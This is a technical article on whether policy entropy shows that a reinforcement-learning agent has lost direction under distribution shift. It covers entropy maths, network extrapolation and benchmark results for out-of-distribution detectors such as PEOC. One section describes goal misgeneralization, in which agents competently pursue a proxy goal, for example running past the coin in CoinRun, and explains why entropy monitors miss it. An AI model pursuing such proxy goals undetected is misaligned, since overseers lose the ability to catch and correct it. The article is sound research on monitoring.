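# Policy entropy as a sign that an agent has lost direction under distribution shift

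## Policy entropy, distribution shift and lost direction

In reinforcement learning, a computer program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that takes in the current situation and gives a probability for each available action. The agent chooses its next action at random according to these probabilities. Policy entropy, also called action entropy, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely.

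Policy entropy is an attractive warning signal because the network already computes the action probabilities, so monitoring it takes almost no extra computation. Agents that have mastered a task often act decisively, so a jump in entropy in unfamiliar surroundings looks like a sign that the agent no longer knows what to do. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) built a detector of unfamiliar situations on the hypothesis that training lowers entropy in familiar ones. A stronger interpretation of the jump is that the agent no longer pursues anything at all. Whether this is right depends on what entropy measures and what it would mean for an agent to lose its direction.

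### Entropy of an action distribution

Claude Shannon gave the formula in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948):

H = −Σ p log p

The sum is over the possible actions, and p is the probability of each. Actions with probability zero add nothing to the sum. Entropy is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms.

Take an agent that can move up, down, left or right. If each move has probability 0.25, each adds 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.347 to the sum, and the total is 1.386 nats, which is log 4. If one move has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the likely move adds only 0.030 and each unlikely one adds 0.046, for a total of about 0.17. Some other cases lie in between:

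| Probabilities of the four moves | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 1.00 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.332 | 0.96 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 0.12 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum, log n for n actions. It always runs from 0 to 1, so it can be used to compare agents with different numbers of actions. Procgen, a suite of 16 video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, has the same 15 actions in every game, so the maximum is log 15, or 2.708 nats. An entropy of 1.386 nats is about half that maximum, but an agent with only four actions would be completely indifferent between them at the same value.

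The entropy formula uses the probability of each action but not its effect. Some Procgen games include actions that do nothing, only so that every game has the same list of 15 actions. A policy that splits its probability evenly between two such actions has an entropy of 0.693 nats, even though the agent reliably does nothing.

A published entropy figure is also often an average over many situations, which can hide complete indecision in a few of them. A four-action agent that is completely undecided in one situation out of eight and certain in the other seven averages 0.17 nats, the same as an agent that always puts 0.97 probability on one move and splits the rest evenly among the other three.

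Many agents, especially robots, choose a number, such as a steering angle, rather than one of a fixed set of actions, such as the buttons in a game. The policy is then a probability density over a range of values, and an integral replaces the sum in the entropy formula. Densities can exceed 1, so this version of entropy can be negative. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, it equals 1.419 + log σ, which gives 1.419 nats for σ = 1 and −0.884 for σ = 0.1. It also depends on the units. A σ of 0.1 radians is 5.73 degrees, so the same policy has an entropy of −0.88 nats in radians and 3.16 in degrees. Changes in entropy are safer to interpret than levels, because doubling σ adds 0.693 nats in any unit.

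Negative entropy values are routine in practice. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), which describes a training method for agents of this kind, sets the target for average entropy at minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. Each of the robot's action dimensions runs from −1 to 1, and a target of −1 nat per dimension allows about as much spread as choosing uniformly from an interval a fifth as wide, so the agent still acts with some randomness.

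### Distribution shift and CoinRun

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for test data that come from a different probability distribution than the training data. The agent may observe different things, or the world may respond differently to its actions. An input unlike those in training is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

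Much of the evidence on entropy and on lost goals comes from CoinRun, a video game introduced by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. It later became part of Procgen. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin gives reward. The level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to reach the coin. A program generates the levels, so the supply of new ones is practically endless.

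The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), improves the policy in small steps, keeping the new probability of each action close to the old one. Most versions add entropy regularization, a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, so a trained agent's entropy depends partly on the size of the bonus its designers chose.

Researchers have created distribution shift in CoinRun in two ways. Sedlmeier and colleagues trained agents on a few levels and then tested them on new ones from the same generator. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere the character could reach. Their agents mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level. New levels change the scenery but not the task, whereas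 moving the coin separates two things that always went together in training, the coin and the right-hand end.

### Scoring a detector: AUROC

A detector of unfamiliar situations scores each situation, here by the policy's entropy, and flags those that score above a threshold. Researchers commonly grade such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar situations that the detector catches against the share of familiar ones that it wrongly flags, across all thresholds. The area is the chance that a random unfamiliar situation scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half.

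Suppose the policy's entropy is 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 in three unfamiliar situations, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in three familiar ones. Pairing each unfamiliar situation with each familiar one gives nine pairs. The values 1.2 and 0.9 are higher than all three familiar values, and 0.3 is higher than two of them. Entropy is therefore higher in the unfamiliar situation in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that entropy tends to be lower in the unfamiliar situations.

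AUROC doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar situations are, so it can make a detector look more useful than it is. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of unfamiliar situations and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones. Those rates are respectable, but if ten situations in a thousand are unfamiliar, the detector catches eight of them and raises 99 false alarms.

A more basic limit is that the positive cases in these experiments are unfamiliar situations, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may still know where it is going. Even an AUROC of 1 would not show whether the agent had lost its direction.

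### Capability failure, goal misgeneralization and aimlessness

After a distribution shift, an agent can fail by acting incompetently on the new inputs (a capability failure) or by competently pursuing a goal its designers did not intend (goal misgeneralization). Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make a similar distinction in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. The unintended goal is typically a proxy goal, one that coincided with the intended goal in training but no longer does after the shift. In CoinRun, for example, "get to the right-hand end" coincides with the intended goal of reaching the coin until the coin is moved.

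Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization by skilfully following the guide and collecting repeated penalties.

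Aimlessness, or loss of direction, is behaviour that no goal explains better than an undirected rule does. An undirected rule specifies how a system responds to what it senses, without mentioning any outcome. The idea goes back to *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares the two kinds of explanation formally, by their probabilities. Some of its examples come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays Go may only react to the current position, yet "it wants to win" describes its play far more briefly than a list of its weights does. An agent can have direction in this sense without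 planning or representing its goal internally.

Aimlessness and capability failure overlap, but they are different. In one path that Orseau and colleagues examined, the system took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon that it could have reached in 36. The navigation was poor, but their method still classed the system as an agent with a goal, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

### One time step and a whole episode

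An entropy reading is taken at a single moment, but aimlessness describes how an agent behaves over a whole episode (one run of the task from start to finish), or at least a long stretch of one.

Policy entropy can be high when an agent is not lost and low when it is. An agent walking to an exit may come to a fork where both branches are equally short. Its entropy jumps to 0.693 nats at the fork and then drops back, but an observer of the whole run would not call it lost. An agent that walks straight ahead and turns right whenever it meets a wall has zero entropy at every step, yet it circles the room indefinitely. The turning rule explains this path without any desire to avoid walls, although Orseau and colleagues, who tried a path of this kind, note the temptation to say that the system has one.

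Averaging entropy over the episode does not solve the problem, because small preferences add up. If the second policy in the table of probabilities above favours moving right, it does so with probability 0.4 and makes each other move with probability 0.2. Its normalised entropy is 0.96 at every step, which is nearly indistinguishable from pure chance. Yet after 500 steps on open ground, the agent will be about 100 squares to the right of where it started, give or take about 17. Whether this drift counts as direction depends on how the agent responds to obstacles, which entropy does not measure. If the agent finds its way round them to keep moving right, a goal explains its path better than a fixed bias does, but if it drifts up against the first wall and stays there, a fixed bias explains the path just as well.

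### The four cases

Entropy can be high or low and behaviour can be directed or undirected, which makes four combinations. "High" here is best taken relative to the same agent's entropy in training, since designers can set that level. All four occur in everyday life:

| | Directed behaviour | Undirected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **High entropy** | A footballer taking a penalty picks a side at random so that the goalkeeper cannot guess it | A small child in a lift presses buttons at random |
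| **Low entropy** | A commuter walks the usual way to the station | A wind-up toy walks into a wall and keeps walking |

Inferring aimlessness from entropy works if nearly all agents are like the child, with high entropy and no goal, or the commuter, with low entropy and a goal. Agents like the footballer, with high entropy and a goal, cause false alarms, while those like the wind-up toy, with low entropy and no goal, are missed. Someone who uses entropy only to raise alarms can tolerate misses, but someone who also takes low entropy as a sign that the agent has a goal cannot.

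How reliably high entropy indicates lost direction depends on the share of high-entropy episodes in which the agent is still directed. Suppose an agent goes through 100 episodes in new surroundings and has high entropy in 20 of them. If it is directed in two of those 20, an alarm triggered by high entropy is right nine times out of ten. If it is directed in 12, the alarm is wrong more often than right, even though those 12 are only 12% of all the episodes. The proportions will vary with the task and the training method, so a result from one game can't be assumed to hold for another.

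The directed column also contains bad behaviour. An agent that runs confidently past the coin is in the same cell as one that runs confidently to it, so even a perfect test for aimlessness would pass both. Langosco and colleagues suspect that this kind of failure is more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent that has kept its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

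## How networks extrapolate: why entropy rises on some unfamiliar inputs and falls on others

A policy network outputs action probabilities for any input of the right format, even a screen of random static. Training optimizes these probabilities only for the training inputs. On an unfamiliar input, the probabilities depend on how the trained weights happen to transform that input, so entropy can rise or fall.

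### The output layer

Most of a network's layers convert the input into a list of numbers called features. The last layer multiplies the features by its weights and adds a bias, a constant that does not depend on the input. This gives one score per action, called a logit:

logit of action a = w_a · φ + b_a

Here φ is the list of features, w_a holds the weights for action a, and b_a is that action's bias. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to every logit changes nothing. Doubling every logit doubles the gaps, which shifts probability toward the actions with the largest logits.

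Take an agent with four moves, biases of zero and logits of (4, 0, 0, 0) in some familiar situation. The table shows what happens if the features, and therefore the logits, shrink to a quarter of their size or double:

| Logits | Probability of the first move | Probability of each other move | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.475 | 0.175 | 1.27 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.948 | 0.017 | 0.26 |
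| (8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.999 | 0.0003 | 0.009 |

The first move has the highest probability in every row. Entropy rises if the unfamiliar input makes the features smaller and falls if it makes them larger.

In real networks, the biases stay the same size when the features shrink. With biases of (2, 0, 0, 0), the probabilities would approach 0.71 for the first move and 0.10 for each of the others as the features approached zero, so entropy would level off at 0.92 nats, well below the maximum of 1.386. An unfamiliar input can also change the mixture of features as well as their size, which can change which action is most probable.

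### Shrinking features

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that their networks' outputs drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the optimal constant solution, which is the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, each gets a probability of 0.1, which gives the highest possible entropy. This pattern contrasts with neural networks' reputation for making confident errors on strange inputs.

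The evidence comes from eight datasets:

| Training data | What differed in the test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Artificial corruptions of varying strength |
| ImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | Sketches and other artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome (product images) | Ordinary photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17 | The same classes, but different subclasses |
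| BREEDS non-living-26 | The same classes, but different subclasses |
| SkinLesionPixels (skin images) | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace (faces, labelled by age) | Blur |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

To measure how unusual each test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier gives to the right answer on the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. Test sets with higher scores had outputs closer to the optimal constant solution. This held for both images and text, and for three training objectives.

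The score can mislead, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. If a test set contains only one kind of image from a varied training set, the two sets are easy to tell apart, so the score is high even though the network has seen plenty of similar images. The Amazon result is also weaker than the rest because the researchers made the shift larger by keeping only the reviews that the network misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident on their mistakes anyway.

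The researchers traced the drift to shrinking features. In a trained network, each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few combinations of features, and the training inputs mostly produce those combinations. An unfamiliar input produces features that only partly match them, so multiplying by the weights gives smaller numbers. The shrinkage compounds from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When the researchers set the features at a late layer to exactly zero, the resulting output closely matched the optimal constant solution.

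For a classifier with equally common classes, small logits would be enough to explain the rise in entropy, because logits of zero give equal probabilities. But shrinking outputs would not explain why the networks that predicted a number and a standard deviation gave larger standard deviations on stranger inputs.

More recent work on classifiers supports the mechanism. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that features are closer to zero for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, even after ordinary training.

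Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. They tested adversarial inputs, in this case images of handwritten digits altered to mislead a classifier. These images were further from the training data than the originals, yet they produced larger features at every layer, and the outputs moved away from the optimal constant solution. In the network that estimated age from faces, blur shrank the features but impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels) enlarged them. The network's age estimates rose as the noise increased. The researchers suspect that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

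An unfamiliar input can still contain a lot of some pattern that mattered in training. For example, a game agent that has learned to jump when it sees a red obstacle might have lower policy entropy on a screen full of red.

### Growing features

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of classifiers built from ReLU units approaches certainty as inputs move further from the training data, so entropy approaches zero. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every logit is a fixed weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

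The theorem concerns an input x multiplied by a larger and larger number α. The argument has three steps:

1. There are finitely many regions, so αx eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. In that region, the logit of class a is α(v_a · x) + c_a, where v_a and c_a are fixed. The gap between two logits therefore grows in proportion to α.
3. Softmax converts an ever larger gap into a probability that approaches 1 for the leading class.

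The theorem holds for almost every starting input x. It assumes that no two classes have identical weights v in any region, since such classes could stay tied forever. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Under this condition, an agent might press two buttons with the same effect equally often in training, but as the input grew, any slight difference in their weights would eventually make it favor one. The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

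Entropy can rise before it falls as α grows. Suppose two actions have logits of 0.3α and 0.1α + 2 in the final region. At α = 5, the second action is more likely and entropy is 0.58 nats. At α = 10, the logits are equal and entropy reaches its maximum of 0.69. By α = 30, the first action is much more likely and entropy has fallen to 0.09. In this case, an alarm triggered by high entropy would flag moderately unusual inputs but miss extreme ones.

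In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) show a similar reversal in a classifier trained on artificial data. The classifier had also been trained on extra, unfamiliar examples to teach it low confidence. Its confidence fell just outside the original data but became high again further out.

Adjusting the temperature, a constant that divides all the logits to make choices more or less random, does not prevent this, because a growing gap between logits still grows after the division. Switching from ReLU to GELU, a smooth relative used in many newer networks, may not help either. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce the curve x² over a limited range. In 14 of them, the output kept growing in both directions outside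 that range. Sigmoid units, which have a maximum output, made a network's output level off.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the features in a layer to a standard overall size, limits the growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks, an idealisation that makes exact analysis possible. It proves that one layer-normalisation step keeps the expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the training data. Without that step, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In the paper's experiments on simple curves, the outputs of ordinary ReLU networks continued in a straight line beyond the data, while those of networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

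A limit on the logits rules out complete certainty but doesn't guarantee high entropy. Logits that level off at (8, 0, 0, 0) still give an entropy of 0.009 nats.

### How both results can hold

The two results concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Hein and colleagues increased the input's magnitude without limit, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed its content and left pixel values in their usual range. A sketch of a dog is unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, but its pixel values are no larger than a photograph's.

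Rocha and colleagues give three reasons why some networks' outputs settle towards a constant while others diverge: softmax outputs cannot exceed 1, normalisation layers limit the features, and the output for a distant input with many dimensions tends to depend on little more than the biases. The softmax limit explains little about entropy, because a policy can give one action a probability of 1 and so have zero entropy. Normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, since Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinking in networks with and without it. The number of input dimensions and the kind of change are therefore more likely explanations.

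By this reasoning, features are more likely to shrink in a game agent that sees pixels, while the theorem is more likely to apply to a robot controller that reads a few dozen joint angles and speeds, especially if a faulty sensor reports a speed far outside the usual range.

### From classifiers to policies

Kang and colleagues left imitation learning and reinforcement learning to future work, so applying their result to policies is an inference. If a policy learns by copying an expert, its optimal constant solution is the expert's overall mix of actions. If it learns from reward, the result applies less directly, because training favours actions that lead to high reward and may include an entropy bonus. The policy's own average mix of actions is still a reasonable guess at what it would fall back on.

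An agent's average mix of moves across familiar situations can have low entropy. Suppose two agents each put a probability of 0.97 on one of four moves in every familiar situation and split the rest equally, giving an entropy of 0.17 nats. The first agent navigates a maze and favours each move equally often. Its average mix is 0.25 for each move, so falling back on that mix would raise its entropy to 1.386 nats. The second plays a game like CoinRun, favouring right in 90% of situations and up in the other 10%. Its average mix is 0.874 for right, 0.106 for up and 0.01 for each remaining move, so falling back on that mix would raise its entropy to only 0.45 nats.

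Both agents would have stopped responding to what they see. The second would drift right whatever it saw, so its behavior would be undirected, yet its entropy would be lower than the 0.69 nats of a directed agent at a fork with two equally good branches.

In general, if a policy falls back exactly on its average mix, the rise over its average entropy in training equals the mutual information between situation and action:

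rise = H(average mix) − average of H over training situations

Mutual information measures how much knowing the situation reduces uncertainty about the action. It cannot be negative, so this kind of fallback never lowers entropy on average. But the rise is small when the agent did much the same thing everywhere in training. Entropy rises by 0.28 nats for the second agent, compared with 1.22 for the first.

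An agent that chooses actions by predicted reward can settle on a single action when its input is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards in an image-labelling task, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Without seeing the image, an agent would expect a reward of −3.5 from each of the ten labels, so abstaining looks best. The agent abstained more often as the researchers added noise. An ordinary classifier in the same task almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer during its training. An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted reward has zero entropy on every input, even when its predictions no longer depend on the input.

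Some direct evidence on policies shows entropy falling. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to copy expert demonstrations, including some of a robot hand opening a door. The input was a list of 39 numbers, and the output was a bell curve over actions, with a mean and a variance. Away from the demonstrations, the variance fell to nearly zero, and it kept falling as training went on. It would have risen there if the networks had fallen back on the expert's overall mix of actions.

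Rudner and colleagues attribute the collapse in variance to the training objective, which pushes the network to use its capacity to fit the demonstrations and does nothing to keep the variance up elsewhere. A network can therefore be most certain where it has no data. Sedlmeier and colleagues' detector relies on the opposite pattern, in which policy entropy is higher on unfamiliar inputs.

For policies trained by reinforcement learning, recent measurements do not yet show whether entropy more often rises or falls on unfamiliar inputs. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured the entropy of PPO agents in eight Procgen games on both training levels and new ones, but averaged the two, which hides any difference between them. After 8 million training steps, average entropy was at least 2.0 nats in six of the eight games, which left little room for a rise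 before the maximum of 2.708. Depending on the game, between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from choices between actions with identical effects, so part of any change on new levels could come from how the agent chooses among equivalent actions.

### Policies that return to maximum entropy

Designers can also build the response to unfamiliar inputs into the network. The collapse that Rudner and colleagues found matters because many robot-learning methods first copy an expert and then improve the copy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from it. The penalty's pull on the new policy grows as 1/σ², where σ is the copy's standard deviation, so a σ ten times smaller makes the pull a hundred times stronger. Where σ is tiny, the agent has to stay close to an action to which the copy assigns high probability without any data to support it. Rudner and colleagues solved this by replacing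 the copy with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance rises away from the data, but such models require a lot of computation on large datasets.

*XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a neural network with stationary features. Before the output layer, a fixed random matrix mixes the features, and periodic functions such as sines and cosines transform the results. Because sin² + cos² = 1, a vector of paired sines and cosines has the same magnitude for every input. An unfamiliar input can change the vector's direction but cannot make it shrink or grow, which removes the two effects in the logit example.

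The output weights are random quantities with mean μ and covariance Σ, a table of their variances and how they vary together. For features φ, the action before a final squashing step follows a bell curve with

mean = μ · φ and variance = φᵀΣφ

Before training, μ is zero and Σ gives every weight the same independent variance, so every state gets the same broad bell curve over actions, centred on zero. Squashing this curve into the permitted range makes it roughly uniform, which is close to maximum entropy. Training on demonstrations changes μ and Σ mainly along the directions of the demonstrated states' features. A state whose features point in a different direction keeps roughly the original, broad distribution.

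The property is exact only with infinitely many features. In practice, the policy changes gradually from confident to random as states become less familiar. The periodic functions act on the network's features, not on the raw state, so if the earlier layers give an unfamiliar state nearly the same features as a familiar one, the policy will be just as confident in both.

Palenicek and colleagues tested the full method on 11 simulated robot-manipulation tasks that give reward only for success. Replacing the stationary policy with a standard network made further training clearly worse in six of them. In one task they examined more closely, the stationary policy improved the training objective's condition number about a hundredfold, which makes optimisation easier. Only the full method succeeded at all on two of the hardest tasks, stacking three blocks and making coffee, although on stacking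 it improved on the copied policy by only 10%.

The researchers attribute the stationary policy's gain to its higher entropy on unfamiliar states, but their evidence, task performance and the shape of the training objective, is indirect. They tested the agents without random action choice, so any benefit from the extra entropy must have come through learning. During training, a policy that acts randomly in unfamiliar states can discover better actions there, whereas a confident copy would keep the agent close to whatever actions the copy happened to output.

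## How well policy entropy detects unfamiliar states

The most direct test of entropy as a novelty detector is PEOC (policy entropy out-of-distribution classifier), which Sedlmeier and colleagues built in 2020. It followed the same group's method for agents that predict the long-term reward of each action and take the best-rated one. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) describes that earlier method, which measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge and that more data could remove. The network has ten separate outputs on top of shared layers, and the disagreement between them is the novelty score. The score worked better the more the test environment differed from the training one. Agents also tended to receive less reward where the outputs disagreed more. A version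 that estimated uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network failed.

The group considered this method limited to agents that choose actions by predicted reward. They proposed PEOC for agents that output action probabilities, such as those trained with PPO.

### PEOC's hypothesis

PEOC rests on the assumption that optimal behaviour is mostly not random. If so, successful training has to lower entropy in the states the agent trains on, and a state with high entropy is probably one it has not met. The detector would be perfect if

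H(π(s)) < H(π(s′)) for every familiar state s and every unfamiliar state s′

where π(s) stands for the policy's action probabilities in state s. Any threshold between the highest familiar entropy and the lowest unfamiliar one would then separate the two sets without error. Sedlmeier and colleagues expected some overlap in practice.

Policy entropy can detect unfamiliar states only if it is low in familiar states and higher in unfamiliar ones. The hypothesis that entropy falls as an agent improves covers only the first half of this condition. A single network computes the probabilities for all states, so a change that lowers entropy on familiar screens can also lower it on new ones. If training lowered entropy from 2.5 to 0.5 nats on both, the detector would do no better than guessing. Entropy did fall as the CoinRun agents improved, which the researchers took as confirmation, but they measured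 it only on the training levels.

### The CoinRun test

Sedlmeier and colleagues trained 40 PPO agents, each on a different set of four CoinRun levels for 2.5 million steps. They kept only the agents whose score converged to the maximum of 10, which left eight. Each then played about 30,000 steps on its four training levels and about 10,000 steps on new levels from the same generator. They counted every state from a new level as unfamiliar.

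For comparison, the researchers trained three detectors that use only the game images, not the policy. An autoencoder compresses each image and reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image. SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL generate artificial outliers and train a network to tell them from real data. The researchers trained these detectors on two thirds of the familiar states and put the remaining third in the test set with a roughly equal number of unfamiliar states.

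| Detector | Median AUROC over eight runs |
|---|---|
| Policy entropy after the first training update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Policy entropy after the last training update | 0.63 |

With the fully trained policy, the familiar state had the higher entropy in more than a third of pairs. Scores ranged from 0.52 in one run, which is close to chance, to 0.76 in another. The policy from the first update was steadier, at 0.71 to 0.78. The paper's conclusion that PEOC reliably detects unfamiliar states refers to this early policy, which nobody would deploy. Someone monitoring a working agent would have the trained policy's entropy, which had the lowest median score of the five.

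### Why the barely trained policy did better

This ordering fits the hypothesis poorly. If entropy detects novelty because training lowers it in familiar states, detection should improve as training goes on. But the detector performed best after the first of 150 updates, when training could have had little effect on entropy.

AUROC ignores the size of the difference in entropy between familiar and unfamiliar states. A policy with an entropy of 2.700 nats in every familiar state and 2.701 in every unfamiliar one would have a perfect AUROC of 1, even though it acts almost at random in both.

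Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network's image-processing layers first learn general features of the game, which happen to separate old levels from new ones. Later, the layers specialize in features that help the agent score, which may be less useful for detecting novelty. They did not test this hypothesis.

For the early part of this explanation to hold, a single update on about 16,700 steps of play would need to have changed the network a lot. General features might also make new levels look different, but they don't explain why entropy is higher there. Chance is not a good explanation either, because all eight runs scored above 0.70. The old and new levels came from the same generator, so a completely untrained network should score below 0.5 about as often as above it.

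The first update may already lower entropy slightly more on the four levels it used, which would be a small-scale version of the original hypothesis. Alternatively, the agents may have visited different kinds of places. With up to 1,000 steps per level, ten episodes in which an agent got stuck would be enough to fill the whole unfamiliar sample with views of a few obstacles. Running an untrained network on the same states would help separate these explanations, because its entropy would reflect any effect of the places visited but not of the update.

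The later part of the explanation is more plausible. An agent that has learned to jump over gaps should react to a gap in much the same way whatever the scenery. But the trained network may still hold information about novelty that entropy does not capture. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group familiar states by the action the policy chooses, fit a bell-curve distribution to each group, and flag states far from these distributions. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, a 2026 paper on switching between controllers, describes this method as using the policy network's own features. If those features still reveal outliers after training, much of the loss in PEOC may come from reducing them to a single number.

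A trained policy's entropy also rises when two moves are about equally good, on both familiar and new levels. After one update, a policy shows little of this variation, so a small difference in entropy between old and new levels would be easier to detect.

### Tests in other games and with other agents

Sedlmeier and colleagues left open whether another training algorithm would give better results. In the closest thing to a replication, *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) also used PPO, but in different games. They trained agents on four Atari games and took unfamiliar states from recordings of people playing advanced levels that the agents had never reached. These real game states are harder to detect as unfamiliar than images with added noise.

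Each agent had several sub-networks, each of which produced its own action probabilities. The researchers averaged these probabilities and took the entropy of the average. They also measured disagreement, meaning how much the sub-networks' outputs differed. The table gives the best entropy result for each game beside the disagreement result for Masksembles, a method in which the sub-networks share some of their units.

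| Game | Entropy (AUROC) | Masksembles disagreement (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Berzerk | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Space Invaders | 0.45 | 0.58 |

Even at its best scores, entropy detected unfamiliar states no better than guessing in any of the four games. Bykovets and colleagues had expected it to be unreliable, because equally good actions and the entropy bonus used in training also affect it. Disagreement between networks did not always work better. An ordinary ensemble of four separate networks scored between 0.40 and 0.51 on the same games, but it had also learned to play very badly.

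This study does not exactly repeat PEOC, because it computed entropy from an average over sub-networks and did not require the agents to reach a maximum score first. Still, a trained policy scored 0.63 in one study and about 0.5 in the other, so I would not expect a much better score in a new game without a specific reason.

Some evidence also comes from a different kind of agent, which learns a model of its world and acts on the model's internal state. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) scores novelty by how far each new observation changes the model's predictions. Policy entropy was only weakly related to this score at every stage of training, whether or not the score indicated novelty. This compares entropy with another signal rather than with the true novelty of each state, so it does not yield an AUROC. But an agent's policy can evidently stay as decisive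 as before when the score indicates novelty.

### Where novelty detection stands now

Research on novelty in reinforcement learning has largely moved to detectors that monitor the environment instead of the policy. In an early benchmark, *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed physical quantities such as gravity in two simple control tasks and corrupted the images in the game Pong. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) showed that a leading detector could miss anomalies that unfold over time, such as the repeated error caused by dust on a camera lens. In a test where the only change was from noise that was independent at each step to noise correlated across steps, the detector's AUROC was about 0.5. Their own method, which uses windows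 of ten steps, reached 0.89 and 0.83.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly. It used a single trained policy for LunarLander, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. Each anomaly began a third of the way through the episode.

| Detector | What it measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state from the current state and action | 0.874 |
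| Time-series features | Unusual patterns over a short window | 0.839 |
| Kernel density | How rare the state is in familiar data | 0.730 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Differences between several next-state predictions | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the data after compression | 0.705 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average familiar state, allowing for correlations | 0.649 |
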